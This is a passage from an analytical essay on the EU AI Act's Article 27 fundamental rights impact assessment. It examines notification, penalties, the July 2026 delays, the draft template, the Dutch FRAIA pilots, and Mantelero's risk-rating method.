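The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on a FRIA it has already done or on an existing assessment by the provider. Reusing its own FRIA is sensible for a bank that introduces the same scoring system in forty branches. Relying on the provider's assessment is harder to defend, because the main argument for a FRIA was that providers know too little about the setting where a system is used. How often deployers can do either depends largely on how strictly authorities read "similar", which Article 27 does not define.

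The deployer must update the information if it considers that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date. If the bank began lending to students in 2029, for instance, its answer to (c) would change. There is no fixed review date, and the deployer itself judges whether an update is needed, so a bank that doesn't monitor its rejections may never conclude that anything has changed.

After the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template. For a bank, that authority will normally be the national financial supervisor. The Act allows one exemption from notification, when an authority has let a system onto the market without the usual conformity assessment for exceptional reasons such as public security. Paragraph 3 does not require approval, so the bank does not have to wait for a reply before it starts scoring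 applicants. The paragraph also does not explicitly require the bank to send later updates.

The results therefore go to an authority, not to the public. Article 49 makes a partial exception for public authorities, which must register themselves and their use of an Annex III system in the EU database before they start using it. Annex VIII lists what they must enter, including a summary of the FRIA's findings. For police, migration, asylum and border control systems, the entry goes into a non-public section and does not include the summary. The bank does not have to register, so a rejected applicant could not look up its assessment.

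CECU called for effective transparency mechanisms so that others can oversee and enforce FRIAs. But publishing a full assessment of a credit or fraud model might reveal trade secrets or help people game the system. These risks are a better reason to remove some details than to publish nothing, and a summary like those public authorities must register would avoid most of the problem.

Article 77 gives public bodies that enforce fundamental rights law, such as equality bodies, access to documents created or kept under the Act if they need them for their work. Since July 2026 these bodies have had to send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must grant access without undue delay and obtain the documents from the deployer if necessary. The bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask the deployer directly. An equality body could therefore obtain the bank's FRIA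 if it had a reason to ask for it, such as complaints about the bank.

The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) wants its members to be involved earlier. In its statement on effective FRIAs, ENNHRI (2025) welcomed the duty and the planned template, and made ten recommendations based on the principle that assessments should take a fundamental rights-based approach. It argued that national human rights institutions are particularly well placed to advise on FRIAs because of their role under Article 77 and their broad mandate to monitor human rights. Article 27 does not give them this advisory role, so deployers may ask for their advice but don't have to.

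### What a breach costs

Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but only for breaches of the duties it lists. For deployers, the list includes the general duties in Article 26 and the transparency duties in Article 50, but not the FRIA duty in Article 27. In 2026, the Digital Omnibus added an entry about cooperation between companies that supply AI systems, but did not add Article 27. Agent Liability EU nonetheless warns deployers of fines of up to €15 million for breaching Article 27.

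Article 99(1) obliges member states to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act, including a breach of Article 27. These must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and they may include warnings and other non-monetary measures. The penalty for skipping a FRIA will therefore depend on national law, and a bank could face a large fine in one country but only a warning in another.

Two groups are in a different position. The first is small and falls under the AI Office, which directly supervises certain systems built on general-purpose AI models when the same company or group developed both the model and the system. If that company also deploys the system, the new Article 75c allows the AI Office to fine it under Article 99(4) for breaching any applicable provision, including those not on the list. One example could be a technology company that runs a publicly funded tutoring service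 on its own model. Financial supervisors generally continue to oversee systems that banks provide.

The other group is public authorities, which Article 26 requires to register. Breaches of that article are subject to fines of up to €15 million. An authority without a FRIA has no findings to summarise, so it cannot complete its registration properly and may be in breach of Article 26. The effect is limited because each member state decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined.

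### The amendments of July 2026

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to its preamble, the high-risk rules as a whole were postponed because technical standards, guidance and the national enforcement authorities were late. The FRIA depends less on technical standards than the provider's duties do, but it needs a template and an authority to receive it, and there was still no template in August 2026.

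The delay also affects systems already in use. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank in the example had started in November 2027 instead of January 2028, it would not have had to carry out a FRIA until such a change.

The exemption may reach further. According to the preamble, it depends on when the first unit of a type and model came onto the market, and it also covers later units with the same design. Read literally, this could let a bank that first uses a scoring product in 2029 avoid the FRIA because another customer bought the same product in 2027. An authority might reject this reading, since the legislators were mainly thinking of providers and certification. The deployer's circumstances would also be new, which is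 a good reason to reject it.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. It is unclear how this deadline fits with a duty that applies to "first use", since an authority may have used its system for ten years by then. The most natural reading is that the authority must carry out the assessment by the deadline.

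The other change concerns the DPIA. Under the 2024 version of paragraph 4, if a DPIA already met any of the obligations in Article 27, the FRIA "shall complement" it. A deployer could read this as permission to write a short supplement to its DPIA, or as an instruction to write a second document that didn't repeat it. The new version keeps the condition but lets the deployer cross-reference the DPIA in the FRIA or copy in the relevant parts. The amended paragraph 5 requires the template to allow for this where relevant.

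The bank could therefore reuse its DPIA's description of the lending process, and perhaps its account of human oversight. It could reuse the DPIA for the discrimination risk in (d) only if the DPIA covered that risk. A cross-reference helps the supervisor only if the supervisor can see the DPIA, so copying the relevant text is safer.

The two forms may become easier to combine. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published a draft template for DPIAs on 14 April 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (2026). If both forms had standard layouts, a deployer could see more quickly which answers it can reuse.

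### The draft template of 16 November 2026

FRA found in interviews that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. The AI Office then drafted the template with FRA's input. The European Commission announced the draft on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

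The draft template is a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1) and guides deployers through the assessment. An accompanying draft explanatory notice explains which deployers need a FRIA, when they must carry it out, and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations. The AI Office also plans an online version that deployers can fill in on the Act's information platform.

Deployers will have to use the template once it is final. Its wording matters because most deployers will in practice assess only what it requires. If the question about (d) requires only a list of risks, the bank can write just "possible discrimination", but it will have to find error rates by group if the question requires them.

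Under paragraph 5, the AI Office's template must help deployers comply "in a simplified manner", and it cannot create duties that the legislators left out. A compulsory proportionality test would probably go too far. An optional question about whether the deployer considered less harmful alternatives would be easier to defend, because the answer would help explain the risks and measures in (d) and (f).

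The same difficulty affects consultation, which appears only in recital 96. The recital suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, especially in the public sector. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it does not oblige the bank to consult any applicants. CECU wants active participation in FRIAs, and *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint, sets out a participatory process for deployers based partly on the recital.

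Defenders of the weaker wording usually argue that the six-week consultation in Article 29a would have been a heavy burden for a small municipality that wanted to use a standard product. This is a fair objection to a long compulsory procedure, but it hardly applies to a question on the form about whom the deployer consulted and what they said. A deployer that had consulted no one could say so in one line, and the authority would at least know that no consultation had taken place.

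The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The European Commission also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the template on one of their own systems, and said it might have to choose among them to balance uses, sizes and countries. Article 27 sets no deadline for the final version. If the template is late, deployers will still have to carry out their assessments from 2 December 2027, because the duty in paragraph 1 does not depend on the template. However, they will have no form to submit.

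## The Dutch model as precedent and template, 2023–2026

By 2023 FRAIA had existed for two years, but many Dutch government bodies still did not know about it. To promote it and collect feedback, the Interior Ministry asked Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, a pool of technology specialists whom the ministry lends to other government bodies, to guide organisations through the assessment. Straatman and colleagues ran these pilot sessions during 2023 and reported on fifteen cases in June 2024.

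### Fifteen pilots

The ministry first invited only municipalities, but too few applied. It then opened the pilots to other bodies and still struggled to fill the places. Seven municipalities supplied eight of the cases. The others came from two provinces, the tax authority, the military police, the Education Inspectorate, the government's digital services agency Logius, and the Open State Foundation, a non-profit whose pilot was not quite finished when the report appeared. The algorithms ranged from machine learning to fixed business rules.

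The standard format took five hours, usually over two or three days, plus half an hour each for an intake interview and an evaluation. Both organisations scheduled one of the five hours for Part 4, the fundamental rights roadmap. If an algorithm affected four rights, the team would have about fifteen minutes per right to work through up to seven steps. Five hours was ample in many cases but too short in others, especially where the team still had choices to make. Rijks ICT Gilde warned organisations in its intake form that they would not complete a full, in-depth FRAIA during the pilot.

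Between three and twenty people attended each session, and Straatman and colleagues now recommend four to eight. In some large groups, a few people led the discussion while others slowed it down because they didn't know the case. Groups limited to the people who could answer the questions had nobody to challenge the answers. The combined list of attendees has more than fifty roles, mostly officials, lawyers, data specialists and suppliers' staff, and one entry is "Citizen".

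Participants generally liked the discussions, including those who had been sceptical. In an interview about the pilots, Straatman and colleagues said that employees from different disciplines often knew little about each other's fields until FRAIA brought them together. Outside developers helped organisations understand the software they were buying, though several said they would have to charge for the extra time.

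Organisations also had many complaints. Most found it redundant to do both a FRAIA and a DPIA because the questions often overlap. Some could not tell whether they had an algorithm or whether it affected a fundamental right, and all of these wanted a quick scan to find out before committing to the full process. Several did not know when an answer was good enough, and FRAIA has no guidelines on this. In some pilots, the team found no infringement of fundamental rights but found ethical problems serious enough to take back to the people responsible. Good moderation brought these problems up, and a less attentive team could have missed them.

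Almost all the organisations brought an algorithm they had already developed or were already using. The pilots are therefore weak evidence of how FRAIA works before an organisation has committed to an algorithm, which is when Article 27 requires an assessment.

### Evidence from the tool's own makers

Utrecht University had written FRAIA, and its staff also trained the Rijks ICT Gilde facilitators. The two organisations then collected participants' opinions of the sessions they had led. The complaints are still fairly credible, because the facilitators had no obvious reason to exaggerate them, and the figures on time and attendance are simple observations. The praise deserves more caution. Straatman and colleagues write that sceptics were always positively surprised, but they also mention organisations where only the person who had arranged the pilot was enthusiastic.

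They discuss the selection problem. Every organisation had volunteered and considered its case good enough to show, so very risky or controversial algorithms were less likely to be included. An agency with a system like the one behind the childcare benefits scandal would have had little reason to apply.

More seriously, the evaluation covered only the process, not the quality of the assessments. Utrecht's facilitators in principle had no access to the completed forms. The report gives no count of the algorithms that the organisations changed or abandoned, and there was no comparison group that used only a DPIA. The pilots therefore cannot show that FRAIA protects anyone's rights, though they do show that Dutch officials can complete it with expert help and often find it useful.

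In *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), Muis, Kamphorst and Straatman base their recommendations to practitioners on fifteen assessments that they say they facilitated. They also call for an informal community where FRAIA users can share practical advice, which many pilot participants had wanted. The number of cases and two of the three authors match those of the pilots, so the article probably describes much the same experience and should not count as independent confirmation.

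The pilot report recommended working with the AI Office to explore "whether and how" FRAIA could be aligned with the AI Act's FRIA, but warned that FRAIA would first need more explanation and adjustment. In the interview, Straatman was more ambitious and wanted FRAIA to become a European standard.

### FRAIA beside Article 27

The table compares the 2022 English text with Article 27 as it stands after the amendments of July 2026.

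| Issue | FRAIA (2022) | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Dutch government bodies | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing |
| Which systems | Any algorithm, including fixed rules | High-risk AI systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Compulsory from 2 December 2027 |
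| Why an algorithm is needed | Part 1, including non-digital alternatives | No explicit question |
| Necessity and proportionality | Tested separately for each right | No explicit test |
| Oversight and complaints | Questions on staff discretion and audits; the right to a remedy is always checked | Description of human oversight, internal governance and complaint mechanisms |
| Consultation | Citizens "possibly" present for some topics | Encouraged in the preamble only |
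| Notification | None | Results go to the market surveillance authority |

FRAIA covers more systems and requires more reasoning than Article 27, which is binding and covers more kinds of organisation. The two therefore overlap less than a reader might expect from their similar names. For example, a municipality that checks parking fines with a fixed rule could use FRAIA but would not need a FRIA, while a private bank that scores loan applicants would need a FRIA but is outside FRAIA's scope.

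FRAIA's fictional example of an algorithm to combat social security fraud shows how much of a Dutch agency's completed FRAIA would carry over to an Article 27 form, assuming the system is high-risk.

Much of the description would transfer easily. To describe the processes in which it will use the system, as element (a) requires, the agency could draw on Part 1 for the problem and objectives and on Part 3 for the decisions that follow from a score. Part 3 also covers whether staff can depart from the score, which helps with human oversight under (e). The mitigating measures from the roadmap and the arrangements for challenging a decision would go under (f).

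The affected groups in (c) and the risks in (d) need more work. FRAIA is organised by right, so the agency would have to go through the discrimination entry and name the national origin groups that its model is likely to select more often. It could then list the extra checks and the stigma as specific harms. But (d) also requires it to consider the provider's information, so it would have to fill the gap in the sample's suitability entry with error rates, preferably by group.

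For (b), it would have to state how long and how often it will use the model, which the sample form does not cover. Even with a completed FRAIA, it would still have to put everything into the AI Office's template, notify the authority, register a summary in the EU database and keep the information up to date.

Article 27 has no separate item for several FRAIA answers, including the comparison with non-digital methods, the legal basis, the red rating, and the conclusions on suitability and necessity. The most important omission is the "No" in the final balancing at step 7. The agency could mention this voluntarily under point (d), but its form would be complete without it.

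An agency that accepted the "No" would drop the algorithm and have nothing to notify. The authority would receive a form only from an agency that had rejected that conclusion or never reached it. The form could list only risks and some sensible measures. The authority could still object under other laws, but it would have to work out for itself that the balance was wrong.

### From precedent to template

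People cite FRAIA in connection with the AI Act for quite different purposes. In July 2024 one of its authors presented it in a webinar, and the slides are on the Council of Europe's site. In *FRAIA*, Muis showed the Dutch assessment next to the December 2023 wording of the EU duty, as an existing practice that other countries could learn from, but she did not compare the two element by element.

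According to her slides, over twenty Dutch government organisations had made FRAIA their standard for high- and medium-risk algorithms, and Norway, Finland, Austria and Italy also used it. The slides do not list the organisations or define "use" in the four countries, where it could mean anything from a national policy to one interested agency. Even if the Dutch figure is right, these organisations are a small share of the country's public bodies.

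Muis also described two legal tools that FRAIA teams had rated low-risk. One matches people who need legal aid with lawyers and mediators, and its team was reassured that people could still find help in other ways. The other helps paralegals prepare cases for a judge, with a large role for human review. A low-risk FRAIA rating does not determine how the AI Act classifies a tool, so teams still need to check the legal classification separately. Annex III includes some systems that assist courts, so the second tool could be legally high-risk unless it performs only a minor preparatory task.

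*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), lists FRAIA, a Catalan model and a Council of Europe method as non-binding tools that can already help. The report is based mainly on 38 interviews in five countries, including the Netherlands, and found that none of the providers and deployers studied assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. It also cites the Dutch pilots as evidence that organisations lack the expertise for such assessments. FRA does not claim that a completed FRAIA satisfies Article 27.

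The Dutch government has gone furthest in presenting the tool as a template. On 17 February 2026 Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) announced a revised Dutch edition. According to the new text, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), the revision streamlines the assessment in response to user feedback and aligns it with the requirements of Article 27. It is meant for high-risk AI systems and other algorithms with a significant impact, a narrower scope than in 2022, as the pilots advised. A separate volume, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), explains the questions. Straatman suggested this split in 2024 because the length of the original put people off.

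FRAIA has a revised edition that its writers say is aligned with the Act. It appeared nine months before the AI Office's draft template, so they could align it only with Article 27, not with the form that deployers will have to submit. Dutch bodies will still have to transfer their answers to that form.

The new edition also states that users do not have to revise assessments made with the first version. This is reasonable advice about IAMA, but it cannot exempt a deployer from Article 27. A municipality with an old assessment may still have to carry out a FRIA if it significantly changes its system's design, or when the 2030 deadline for public authorities arrives.

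### Rating likelihood and severity

Mantelero, FRAIA's most detailed academic critic, accepts its questions in his 2024 article as a possible model for the first phase of a FRIA, in which the deployer describes the system and identifies the rights at stake. He likes the early question about alternatives to AI and would repeat it at the end. He is less convinced by Part 2, whose questions on data quality and security are not linked to particular rights. A security weakness might expose medical records in one system and have no effect on fundamental rights in another.

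He objects mainly to the colour rating, because red, yellow and green measure only how seriously an algorithm interferes with a right. Risk also depends on how likely the harm is, so he calls the model "incomplete".

In Mantelero's own method, experts give four ratings for each affected right, each from low to very high:

- probability, meaning how likely the harmful consequences are;
- exposure, meaning how much of the group at risk they could affect;
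- gravity, meaning how serious the harm to the right would be;
- effort, meaning how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

One matrix combines probability and exposure into likelihood, a second combines gravity and effort into severity, and a third combines likelihood and severity into an overall level of risk for that right. The assessor then chooses measures to prevent or reduce the harm and rates the risk again. Mantelero avoids numerical scores because they would suggest false precision.

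Exposure is a share of the affected group, not a headcount. Mantelero gives the example of a health system that discriminates against people with a rare disease. If only 5,000 people have the disease, a scale based on absolute numbers could put the case in its lowest band even though the system might harm them all.

FRAIA's lack of a likelihood rating is a gap, but it matters more for some harms than for others. Suppose two agencies use similar fraud models, and one model wrongly flags ten times as many people as the other. FRAIA could give both the same colour, and the difference would appear only later, when the team considers whether the model is suitable. Mantelero's ratings would show it at once. In FRAIA's own fraud example, however, the stigma comes from checking certain groups more often, which the model does even when it works as planned. That harm is close to certain, so a likelihood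 rating would add little. The hard question is whether the harm is justified, which Mantelero leaves to a separate balancing test after the ratings.

He also objects that FRAIA links an algorithm's effectiveness to the seriousness of its interference, as if working well could justify infringing a right. Proof that tracking drivers saves money, he argues, does not reduce the harm to their privacy. He is right about that, but the objection reads FRAIA somewhat unfairly. Strong evidence of effectiveness is an additional requirement for a red algorithm and does not excuse the interference, so the fraud model can pass the suitability test and still fail overall.

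### The case against long questionnaires

Mantelero thinks a fixed list of questions cannot capture the context in which a deployer uses a system. The choice of questions may be biased, people tend to give answers that confirm what they already believe, and the list may miss important facts. He would draw on existing checklists but let experts choose the questions for each case. A standardised checklist would make sense if laypeople did the assessment, but he believes they shouldn't.

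The Catalan data protection authority has turned Mantelero's method into a template and a free program. Mantelero led the working group, and the authority presented the model to the Catalan parliament in January 2025 with four real cases. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that the authority called the model the first methodology of its kind in Europe applied to specific cases. The claim is debatable, since Utrecht had tested FRAIA with four Dutch public bodies in early 2021. Mantelero's university argued that the Catalan cases showed how to streamline the procedure by avoiding long checklists.

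The program, released on 7 October 2026, guides the user from a description of the system through the four ratings to mitigation and the remaining risk. The authority says the results depend on the information and assessments the organisation enters. A user who underrates the gravity of a harm will therefore get a reassuring result, just as a FRAIA team can by choosing yellow instead of red.

A combined Catalan form, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, has 64 pages, but the fundamental rights assessment takes up only the last five, which contain a short questionnaire and the matrices. Most of the rest concerns data protection, so a deployer that needs both assessments would have a long form to fill in. Mantelero also still uses questionnaires. His May 2026 note for EU-funded researchers includes one for researchers and one for reviewers, along with a worked case study. He objects mainly to long,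 generic lists that replace expert analysis.

The evidence for his method has the same weakness as the Dutch evidence. He reports positive feedback from three expert meetings between 2022 and 2024, and the conclusion drawn from the Catalan cases comes from the university that led the work. Nobody appears to have given the same system to two teams, one using FRAIA and the other using the matrices, to see which finds more problems.

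FRAIA's defenders can reply that its questions are meant to start a discussion. Straatman and colleagues stress that FRAIA "does not test; it facilitates", and after the revision Dialogic's *Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)* (2026) still describes it as an instrument for discussion and decision-making. On this view, a long list of questions is useful because it makes the data scientist explain the error rate to the lawyer and the case officer. A single expert with a matrix might produce a better rating, but the people who will run the system would learn less. Many organisations have no such expert. FRA found demand for templates and questionnaires among providers and deployers, and one respondent wanted a checklist because it would point out risks they might otherwise overlook.

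The reply is convincing for most of FRAIA, but less so for Part 4. Participants often found that part complicated, and in some pilots the facilitators prepared it beforehand so that the group would identify the correct rights. Some organisations also wanted outside help judging how serious an interference was. The Dutch method therefore also depends on experts for the part of the assessment that Mantelero would have them lead.

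Defending FRAIA for the discussion it prompts also weakens the case for using it as an Article 27 template. Straatman and colleagues themselves consider it insufficient as an accountability tool. A market surveillance authority that receives a form has not heard the discussion, so it needs the error rates, the affected groups and the reasons in writing.

The two approaches are compatible, and FRA's four-step outline combines them. The assessor describes the system, identifies the people it may affect, and rates how severe and how likely the harm to each right is after mitigation. Finally, the assessor decides whether the interference is necessary and whether the remaining risks are proportionate to the benefits, taking into account ways of reaching the same goal without AI.
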